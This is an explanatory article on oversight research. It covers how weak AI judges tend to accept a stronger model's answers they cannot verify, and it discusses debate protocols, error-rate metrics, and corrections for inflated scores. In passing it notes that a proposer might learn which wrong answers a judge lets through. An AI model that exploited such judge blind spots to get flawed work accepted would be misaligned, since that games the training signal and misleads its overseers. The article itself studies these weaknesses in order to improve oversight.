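# Judge bias toward agreeing with strong proposers when the judge cannot verify the answer

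## A weak judge scoring a stronger model's answers

In AI research, a weak judge is a person or model that scores the answers of a more capable model, called the proposer. The judge reads a question and the proposer's answer, then gives a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". In an experiment, the researchers know the ground truth, which is whether the answer really is correct, and hide it from the judge. Most weak judges are reference-free, meaning they work without an answer key.

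An answer is unverifiable for a particular judge when that judge cannot establish whether it is correct with the knowledge, skill and tools it has. The judge must still return a verdict, and it may rely on how well the answer reads or on how often the proposer tends to be right. If it then accepts answers more often than the evidence it can check warrants, it has an agreement bias. A judge that decided by coin toss would be no better at checking answers, but it would not favor the proposer.

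There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below one trillion. A person with pen and paper, or a small language model that cannot run code, can test whether one modest number is prime but cannot count them all. If a proposer is asked for this count, it may give the true number or one with two digits swapped, and a judge with these limits may accept or reject either.

| Proposer's answer | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
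|---|---|---|
| 37,607,912,018 (correct) | Correct acceptance | False rejection: the judge cannot reproduce the count and marks it wrong |
| 37,607,912,108 (wrong) | False acceptance: the number looks right and the judge lets it through | Correct rejection |

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that cannot verify an answer may still be able to reject some wrong ones. For example, a judge that knows the standard estimate for the number of primes, the logarithmic integral, can place the count below one trillion to within about 40,000 and reject an answer of 30 billion. The estimate is too coarse to catch an answer with two digits swapped that is off by only 90.

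Theoretical computer science has older terms for limits on the same two errors. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier that a claim is true. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the usual conditions. Completeness requires the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>c</sub>, which limits false rejection. Soundness requires it to reject a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>s</sub>, whatever the prover does, which limits false acceptance. A false acceptance rate measured on one proposer's honest mistakes does not establish soundness. The rate could be higher for a different proposer, especially one that has learned which answers the judge tends to accept.

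### Where such judges work

A weak judge's scores have the widest effect when they are used for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward outputs that earn high ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the rating. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers rely on such ratings for creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where no program can test the output. Human ratings are expensive and usually come from a batch that people labeled earlier, so they can lag behind a model that keeps changing.

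Benchmark authors use model judges too, mostly when answers vary too much in form for a script to check them against a key. Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that strong model judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but the answer people prefer is not always the true one. A developer can also sample many solutions to one problem and keep the one a judge ranks highest. A weak judge does poorly at this, because choosing the highest-ranked solution also favors solutions that the judge overrates.

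People still do some of the judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), lay judges with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 assessed factual claims about the disease after AI models had argued over them.

Mathematics now provides a large-scale example. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with code for the proof-checking language Lean (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026), so human or AI readers have to judge more than half from the text alone.

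### Missing information, missing skill, too little time

Whether an answer is verifiable depends on who is judging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of judges who lack information. Its judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. They could have answered well with the text in front of them, but they saw only the experts' arguments and short verified quotations, which together could reveal on average at most 1.8% of a story per round. General knowledge did not help because the stories are invented. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer.

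A judge can see all the relevant material and still lack the skill to verify an answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separated this problem from missing information by adding tasks in mathematics, logic and science where judge and proposer see the same material and differ only in ability. Elasky and colleagues study only this gap in ability. In one of their pairings, the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles unaided, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%. Quotations would not help the judge, because it already sees the full puzzle and the proposed grid.

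Lack of time is what most often keeps people from checking an answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A separate task used exam questions that required specialist knowledge. In each group of five, one participant did far better than the rest without any help, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. The researchers excluded both from the results. For those two, the questions were too easy to count as unverifiable, so including them would have changed what the experiment measured.

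A protocol that shows the judge the relevant passage may greatly help a reader who has not seen the story without helping a model that cannot follow the reasoning. A gain in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a gain in the other.

### When checking is easier than solving

Using a weak judge makes sense only if judging takes less ability than answering. Sometimes it clearly does, as when checking the factors of a large number by multiplying them is much easier than finding them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares this to the complexity classes P and NP, which are roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. The check is quick because the answer comes with a witness, a piece of evidence that the judge can test.

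Random checks can reduce the work of verifying an answer. To check a claimed matrix product AB = C, a judge can draw a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. A wrong product passes each round with probability at most 1/2, so five independent rounds leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) compares this test with a simpler one, in which a conference organizer checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule for conflicts. Each check is easy, but its chance of finding an error depends on how widespread the errors are. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, one random check finds the conflict with probability 1/200. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% would take about 600 random checks, three times as many as checking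 every requirement once.

Many answers come with no evidence that a judge could check. A judge told that there are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion cannot test that number without counting them. A weak Go player cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far above human strength, is the best one, because that depends on all the games that could follow. A long proof does include its evidence, but verifying it in one pass may take more attention or knowledge than the judge has. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a programming task whose specification is partly in ordinary language and relies on unstated knowledge of the world. Formal verification tools therefore do not apply, and the verifier could not have written the program itself.

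Irving and colleagues show how an opponent can make the prime count checkable. The proposer states the count below one trillion and the count below half a trillion. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must be wrong, and the opponent names that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 halvings, the dispute is over one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and run that one small test. The method needs an opponent strong enough to know which half is wrong, and a question that breaks neatly into pieces. Few questions outside mathematics break up this neatly.

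A mechanical checker such as Lean establishes that a proof supports the statement in the code, but a reader must still confirm that this statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. OpenAI warns in its own notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the papers without Lean code "could have issues". The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

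### From debate to weak AI judges

Experiments in which a weak judge scores a strong model grew out of a concern that human ratings would fail as a training signal once tasks became too complicated for people to judge. Irving and colleagues argued this in 2018 and proposed debate as a remedy, assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their one experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The classifier's handicap was missing information, so the result is weak evidence about judges who lack skill.

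In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that is more capable than they are at a task but less capable than experts. The experts come in only at the end, to grade the outcome. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, with known correct answers in place of the experts. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The study was small, with four participants per task after exclusions and 100 questions each. The participants were also answering questions with a model's help, which is not quite the same as judging its answers.

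Researchers later settled on a few formats. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a worst-case version of RLHF, one model or person argues to the judge for one answer. The researchers assign that answer in assigned consultancy, and the consultant chooses it in open consultancy. In debate, two models or people argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. A critic is a second model that examines the proposer's answer and tells the judge whether it agrees. In proposer-critic debate, the judge sees the arguments of both.

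Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with weaker language models, mainly because models are cheaper and allow faster experiments. They covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and made about five million model calls, a scale that would be impractical with human volunteers. However, a weak model may make different mistakes than a person would. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary fine-tuning prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates, and they suggested comparing their results with studies of human judges.

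In most of this work, the judge chose between two answers, one of them correct. Elasky and colleagues instead had the judge label a single answer correct or incorrect, which is closer to how a reward works in training. They took the ground truth from test cases for programming problems and from hidden solutions for the grid puzzles. Researchers need questions that they can settle but the judge cannot, which rules out creative writing and most other fields where developers depend on weak judges. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to those fields.

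### Other ways in which a judge can lean

Several better-known biases can raise or lower acceptance without any deference to the proposer.

- Position bias favors an answer for its place in the prompt, such as first of two.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias, favors the longer answer.
- Self-preference, or self-enhancement bias, favors text that the judge model wrote itself.
- Sycophancy toward users is a model's habit of going along with the opinions of the person it is talking to, whereas agreement bias favors the answer under review, whoever is asking.

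In practice, deference to a stronger proposer is hard to separate from other judge biases. If a stronger proposer writes longer answers, a judge that prefers long answers will accept more of them and will appear to be deferring to strength. Elasky and colleagues also drew the proposer and judge in every pairing from the same model family, so a preference for familiar prose could account for part of the acceptance they measured. Position bias is easier to rule out in their experiments because the judge sees only one answer.

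## Measuring agreement apart from the ability to judge

A judge that accepts every answer can still have respectable accuracy. Suppose a proposer answers 120 questions and gets 73 of them right, which is 60.8%. A judge that accepts all 120 answers is right about those 73, so its accuracy is also 60.8%, even if it reads none of them. If the proposer were right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%.

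This judge has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0. Researchers usually combine the two rates into one number, and the choice of metric matters. In the formulas below, g is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct.

- Accuracy is g × TPR + (1 − g) × TNR. When most answers are correct, it depends almost entirely on TPR.
- Balanced accuracy is the plain average, (TPR + TNR)/2.
- Youden's J is TPR + TNR − 1. It is 0 for any judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect judge. Because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, the two always rank judges in the same order.
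- Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. F1 for "correct" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (here the TPR). In counts it is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct acceptances, FP of false acceptances and FN of false rejections. F1 for "incorrect" is 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN), where TN is the number of correct rejections.

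The judge that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a J of 0. Its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.378.

Accuracy and macro-F1 also change with g, the share of answers that are correct, even if the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 has an accuracy of 60.5% and a macro-F1 of 0.55 when half the answers are correct. When 92.5% are correct, its accuracy is 90.7% and its macro-F1 is 0.62. J, which is TPR + TNR − 1, is 0.21 in both cases.

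Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy. They compare two judges of policy violations on a set where 8.3% of responses are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Accuracy and macro-F1 are both higher for B, but Youden's J, which ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy, is higher for A (0.61 to 0.49). In 100,000 simulated cases, balanced accuracy selected the judge that was best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The size of this advantage may not carry over to real judges, because the simulated judges' error rates were drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and real judges' error rates are not distributed that way.

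### Fourteen models judging feedback on code

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of the two rates for this kind of task. It had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. The judges saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, but no answer key for the feedback itself. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Some of the invalid feedback gave wrong advice, and some referred to code that was not in the student's program.

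Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this asymmetry agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. Of the 14 judges, it rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (a TNR of 53.5%) and accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (a TPR of 83.8%).

Combining the judges has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same errors. The 14 judges unanimously recognized 58% of the valid items but only 2% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge, so no vote could catch them.

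Jain and colleagues compared each method's estimate of the share of a model's feedback that was valid with the experts' figure. The worst estimate by any single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A simple majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, largely because almost a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. After the researchers repaired most of those verdicts, its largest error was 4.8 points. The most accurate voting rule was a minority veto, which marks an item invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. Its largest error was 2.8 points. The veto raised the true negative rate to 30.9%, from 19.2% under majority voting, and kept the true positive rate at 95.5%. The researchers needed human labels to choose the four-vote threshold.

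A small error in the overall score does not mean a judge is good at finding mistakes. The 17.6-point error came from a judge that rated 75.2% of a model's feedback as valid, when experts rated 92.8% as valid. Because so little of the feedback was invalid, a lenient judge could accept nearly all of it and still get close to the experts' figure, while a strict judge would end up far below that figure by rejecting valid feedback.

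The low TNR does not by itself establish an agreement bias either. When 92.5% of the feedback is valid, a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 accepts 94.4% of it, about two points more than the valid share. A judge that could barely tell valid feedback from invalid, and accepted feedback at roughly the rate at which it is usually valid, would produce similar figures. Separating leniency from lack of ability requires a model of how the judge reaches its verdict.

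### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, provides one such model. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression on a scale from "looks wrong" to "looks right", and that the judge accepts the answer whenever the impression passes a threshold. Correct answers tend to land higher on the scale than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the two groups form bell curves of equal width.

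Two numbers then describe the judge. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, which in terms of TPR and TNR are:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)]

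The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. A negative c means the judge is lenient, and a positive c means it is strict.

For a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, roughly the limits that Jain and colleagues report, d′ is 1.751 − 0.674, or 1.08. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 0.986 − (−0.088), or 1.07. Under the signal-detection model, Gemini is much stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table, which assumes that 92.5% of the answers are correct, also includes a judge that accepts every answer.

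| Judge | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 92.5% | 0.48 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Illustrative lenient judge | 0.96 | 0.25 | 90.7% | 0.62 | 0.21 | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.838 | 0.535 | 81.5% | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.07 | −0.45 |

The judge that accepts everything ranks first on accuracy, the lenient judge ranks first on macro-F1 by a small margin, and Gemini ranks first on J. The lenient judge and Gemini are tied on d′. J differs from d′ here because it also depends on the threshold. A judge with no ability has a J of 0 at any threshold, but for a judge with some ability, J rises as the threshold nears the midpoint. With a d′ of 1.08, J can range from just above 0 to 0.41.

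The first row has no d′ because z(1) is infinite. The standard correction, used for instance in *Diagnostics and Training of Affordance Perception in Healthy Young Adults*, replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases the rate is based on. This correction can mislead when a judge never rejects anything. The judge that accepted all 120 answers, 73 correct and 47 wrong, cannot tell them apart at all, but it gets a d′ of 0.16 only because the two groups differ in size, which makes their adjusted rates differ.

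### An older model, in which the judge knows or guesses

A different account of leniency leads to a different verdict on Gemini. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub>, and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>. It follows that:

TPR = P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) P<sub>+</sub>

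TNR = P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>+</sub>)

Adding the two equations and subtracting 1 gives P<sub>c</sub>, so P<sub>c</sub> equals Youden's J. The guessing rate P<sub>+</sub> is (1 − TNR)/(1 − J), and a value above 0.5 means the judge leans toward acceptance.

Thakur and colleagues applied this to eleven language models that judged answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges had the reference answers, so they mostly had to compare two short texts. Even so, nearly all leaned toward "correct" when they guessed. Llama 3 70B, one of the best judges, had a P<sub>c</sub> of 0.87 and a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.90. Llama 2 70B had 0.66 and 0.99. JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for judging, leaned toward "incorrect", with a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.19. Much of this was not visible in the judges' percentage agreement with human graders. Some judges that agreed with the humans on more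 than 90% of answers still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human score.

On this account, the lenient judge in the table knows the answer in 21% of cases and accepts the proposed answer in 95% of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro knows it in 37% of cases and accepts the proposed answer in 74% of the rest. Gemini would be both stricter and better informed than the lenient judge, whereas under signal detection it is only stricter. A single TPR and TNR for each judge are not enough to tell which account is right.

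To find out whether d′ or J better describes a judge, one can make the judge more or less lenient and record how its rates of accepting correct and incorrect answers change together. The points trace a curve if d′ stays constant and a straight line if J does. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* makes the general point that every accuracy measure computed from one pair of rates assumes a particular shape for this curve.

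Recent tests on language models fit signal detection theory fairly well. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports 72 comparisons in which the researchers tried to change how readily a model gave one response. The changes mainly affected the threshold, c, while sensitivity, d′, moved by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where no condition was saturated, c shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times. Dong and colleagues added a direction to a model's internal activations and then trained the model to imitate the altered version. This shifted the threshold but did not significantly change sensitivity. Their models were deciding whether an action was warranted, which is a simpler task than checking a stronger model's proof or program.

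Three cautions apply to c and d′ when the subject is agreement bias.

The two curves may not be equally wide. Wrong answers could easily vary more than correct ones in how right they look, since some contain a glaring mistake and others a subtle one. In that case, according to the eyewitness paper, d′ changes with the threshold, so two judges with the same d′ may not be equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

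The value of c also depends on which answers are being judged. Suppose the lenient judge keeps the same cutoff but sees less convincing wrong answers and accepts 25% of them instead of 75%. Its c changes from −1.21 to −0.54, which makes it look far less lenient. When c is compared across tasks or proposers, a judge can therefore seem more deferential only because the wrong answers are more convincing. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing questions for which a rule computes the strength of the evidence, but nobody has such a scale for proofs or programs.

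Finally, c reflects every reason for preferring one response, including a preference for a particular word. In *Represented but misread*, changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average, more than many real differences between judges. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions, for example by asking whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "No" favored acting. For four of 16 models, a preference for the word "No" explained nearly all of their apparent caution. An experimenter can do the same with a judge by asking whether the answer is correct in half the trials and whether it is wrong in the other half.

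### How a lenient judge inflates scores

Developers often report the share of answers that a judge accepts as if it were the proposer's accuracy. The accepted share, P, contains the correct answers that the judge accepts and the wrong ones that it lets through:

P = g × TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR)

A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 gives a proposer that is right 70% of the time a score of 0.672 + 0.225, or 89.7%. It gives one that is right 90% of the time 93.9%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the proposers shrinks from 20 points to 4.2 because it is multiplied by J, which is 0.21 here.

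This judge's scores are too high for any proposer that is right less than 94.9% of the time, and too low above that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for this threshold as (1 − TNR)/(2 − TPR − TNR). The threshold equals the guessing rate P<sub>+</sub> in the model of Thakur and colleagues, where the reported score is a weighted average of the proposer's true accuracy and P<sub>+</sub>.

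Anyone who knows the judge's two rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

g = (P + TNR − 1)/(TPR + TNR − 1)

For a score of 89.7%, the corrected estimate is 0.147/0.21, or 70%. Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Its weakness is that dividing by J magnifies errors in the reported score. When J is 0.21, a one-point error in the score becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimate.

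The two rates are estimates as well, and TNR is the harder one to pin down because wrong answers are often scarce. If a developer thought that TNR was 0.30 when it was really 0.25, the corrected accuracy in this example would come out as 76% instead of 70%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For a large test set, the variance of the estimate is approximately

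[(1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m<sub>0</sub> + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m<sub>1</sub>] / J²

where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people have labeled. They suggest labeling a few of each first and then spending the remaining effort on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For a much better judge than the one above, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, they still needed about 200 labeled answers, half of each kind, to get an interval less than 10 points wide in one of their examples.

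Jain and colleagues built their second remedy on the formula for P. They fitted 42 unknowns to the acceptance rates from all 196 pairings of 14 proposers and 14 judges. The unknowns were each proposer's accuracy and each judge's TPR and TNR. They used human labels for some of the proposers to anchor the fit. Without labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 points. When they used labels for five of the six labeled proposers, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points, averaged over all six choices of which to leave out.

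That is less impressive than it looks next to the minority veto's 2.8 points, because 2.8 was the largest of the veto's six errors, not their average. The six proposers also had similar scores, with five of them between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each proposer scores the average of the other five, without consulting any judge, would be off by 2.3 points on average.

Reusing a judge's rates for a new proposer assumes that the rates do not depend on whose answers the judge is evaluating. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this is a strong assumption. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on multiple-choice questions by showing the judge a model's reasoning with the final answer removed. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of the sound answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 74.6% of those by Gemma 3 12B. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and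 0.09 for Gemma.

Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on Qwen widened that gap to 33 points, and the true difference fell well outside the confidence interval. On mathematics questions, the judge's J differed less between the two models, and the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. The correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points between models that were almost equally accurate. A developer who wants to correct a score therefore needs labeled answers from the proposer being scored, and even those may not be enough when J is as low as 0.09. The assumption that the judge's rates carry over to a new proposer is especially doubtful when that proposer is stronger than the old ones, since its mistakes may be harder to spot.

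### The dispute over macro-F1

Researchers have disagreed about which measure to use when testing whether debate helps a weak judge. Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 in several pairings of models, compared with open consultancy. They preferred macro-F1 to accuracy because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, and agreeing raises a judge's accuracy whenever the proposer is mostly right.

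In an online discussion in June 2026, another debate researcher objected that macro-F1 could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. It favors judges whose verdicts are evenly divided, so a protocol might score better merely by making the judge reject more often. As an example, the researcher gave an F1 score of 0.5 for a judge that accepts half of the answers at random and 0.18 for one that accepts 90% at random.

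The second figure is too low. If half of the answers are correct, a random judge that accepts 90% of them has an F1 of 0.64 for "correct" and 0.17 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.40. (The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.18, which may be where the number came from.) The objection still holds, because two judges that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones differ by 0.10 in macro-F1, even though both have an accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Earlier debate experiments could rely on plain accuracy because exactly half of the positions argued were correct, but here the proposer chose its own answers and was usually right.

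Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge accepts, and ran two checks. First, they estimated how much of debate's gain over consultancy random judges would show. In one pairing on programming problems, the proposer was right 73.7% of the time, and the judge accepted 86.4% of answers under consultancy and 79.0% under debate. Random judges with those acceptance rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.487 and 0.498, a difference of about one point. The measured gain was 14 points, from 0.692 to 0.833. Second, they replaced macro-F1 with J, and debate kept a statistically significant advantage in all five pairings where they had reported one.

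These checks rule out a gain produced by random verdicts, but J also rises when a judge with some ability moves its threshold toward the midpoint. The published figures for the programming pairing are enough to test for this, because the proposer's accuracy, the acceptance rate and macro-F1 together determine TPR and TNR. TPR works out at about 0.95 under both protocols, while TNR rises from 0.38 under consultancy to 0.67 under debate. The threshold became stricter, with c going from −0.98 to −0.62, but d′ also rose, from about 1.4 to 2.1. With sensitivity at its consultancy level, no threshold could have produced a J above 0.51, and J under debate was 0.62. If the equal-width model holds, the judge in this pairing became less lenient and also better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

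## How hard questions and strong proposers change the judge's errors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured separately how question difficulty and proposer strength affect a judge's TPR and TNR. Hard questions mostly lowered the TPR, so judges rejected more correct answers, while strong proposers mostly lowered the TNR, so judges accepted more wrong ones.

The researchers used each of 15 language models, from Gemma 2 2B (two billion parameters) to GPT-4o, as both proposer and judge. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 multiple-choice problems in logic and science. Every model answered every question 64 times. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of correct answers across all 15 models, and sorted the questions into four groups of equal size,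 from hardest to easiest.

The judging used a sample of eight answers per model and question, four correct and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each. The judge read the question and one answer without an answer key, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The prompt attributed every answer to "an AI assistant" so that a judge could not favor a model because of its name.

### Rejecting correct answers to hard questions

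TPR rose steadily from the hardest group of questions to the easiest, across subjects and model families, but TNR showed no consistent trend. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automated rewards, gives the false-rejection rates from this experiment as 49.0% in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. These rates are probably for GPT-4o, the judge whose false rejections Zhou and colleagues counted group by group, although the survey lists them as if they were for Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in its TNR figures.

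Zhou and colleagues suggest this happens because judges tend to solve the question themselves while checking. On a hard question, the judge often gets the wrong answer. It then sees that the proposer's answer differs from its own and concludes that the proposer made the mistake.

One example is a probability problem that the 15 models solved in only 7.5% of attempts. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. How likely are the two bags to end up with the same contents? Bob draws from six balls, two of which share a color, and the bags match if he moves either of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The small model Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as judge, accepted the count of six possible draws and two favorable ones, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected 1/3.

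To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group and looked at the ones GPT-4o had rejected. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether GPT-4o's reasoning included its own solution with a mistake in it. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections included such a solution.

This makes re-solving a substantial cause of false rejection, but it leaves about six in ten of the rejections unexplained. The count also covers only rejected answers. GPT-4o may have made similar mistakes before accepting correct answers, and if it did so nearly as often, the mistakes would explain less than 39.1% of the false rejections.

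Some of the remaining cases may not be real errors by the judge. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct whenever its final result matched the key, even if the reasoning was wrong. When hardly any model can solve a multiple-choice question, more of the correct answers will be lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. If the judge rejects such an answer because of its reasoning, that still counts toward the false-rejection rate.

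The experiment defines hard questions as those the judges themselves usually fail, so a lower TPR on them is expected if judges work by re-solving the question. The trend also held when difficulty was measured by how much eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B varied, although this too measures what is hard for a language model.

### What pure re-solving would look like

It is easy to work out how a judge would behave if it did nothing but solve the question and compare. Let s be the chance that the judge solves the question. Let m be the chance that the judge, when both it and the proposer are wrong, has the same wrong answer as the proposer. If the judge's success does not depend on whether the proposer succeeded, then:

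TPR = s

TNR = 1 − (1 − s)m

J = s − (1 − s)m

On open-ended questions, two wrong answers rarely match, so m is close to 0. This judge would then accept almost no wrong answers, but it would reject a correct answer whenever it failed to solve the question itself.

Judges do worse on multiple-choice questions because their wrong answers match the proposer's wrong answers more often. With three options, a judge that never solves the question and picks at random between the two wrong options will match a wrong proposer half the time. Its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 0.5, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why some judges scored below 0.5 on hard reasoning problems. More generally, with k options and mistakes spread evenly across the wrong ones, J is above 0 only when s is above 1/k, the success rate of random guessing.

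A judge can also err by trusting its own understanding over a correct answer. In another example from the same paper, the premises state that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, and the question asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer in the key is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile, and Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer. Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama's reasoning mostly correct but rejected the answer because, from its own understanding, it concluded that the answer had to be "no".

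A judge that only solved the question itself and compared answers would be strict. Most AI judges are lenient, so they must often be doing something else.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the re-solving account more directly by controlling the answer the judge used for comparison. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions and full solutions, on topics such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. They first corrected 15 of the 40 reference answers, all written by GPT-4, because they were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

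Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. Each judge had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

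The table gives agreement with the human graders as Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In these trials, the judge saw one answer at a time.

| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
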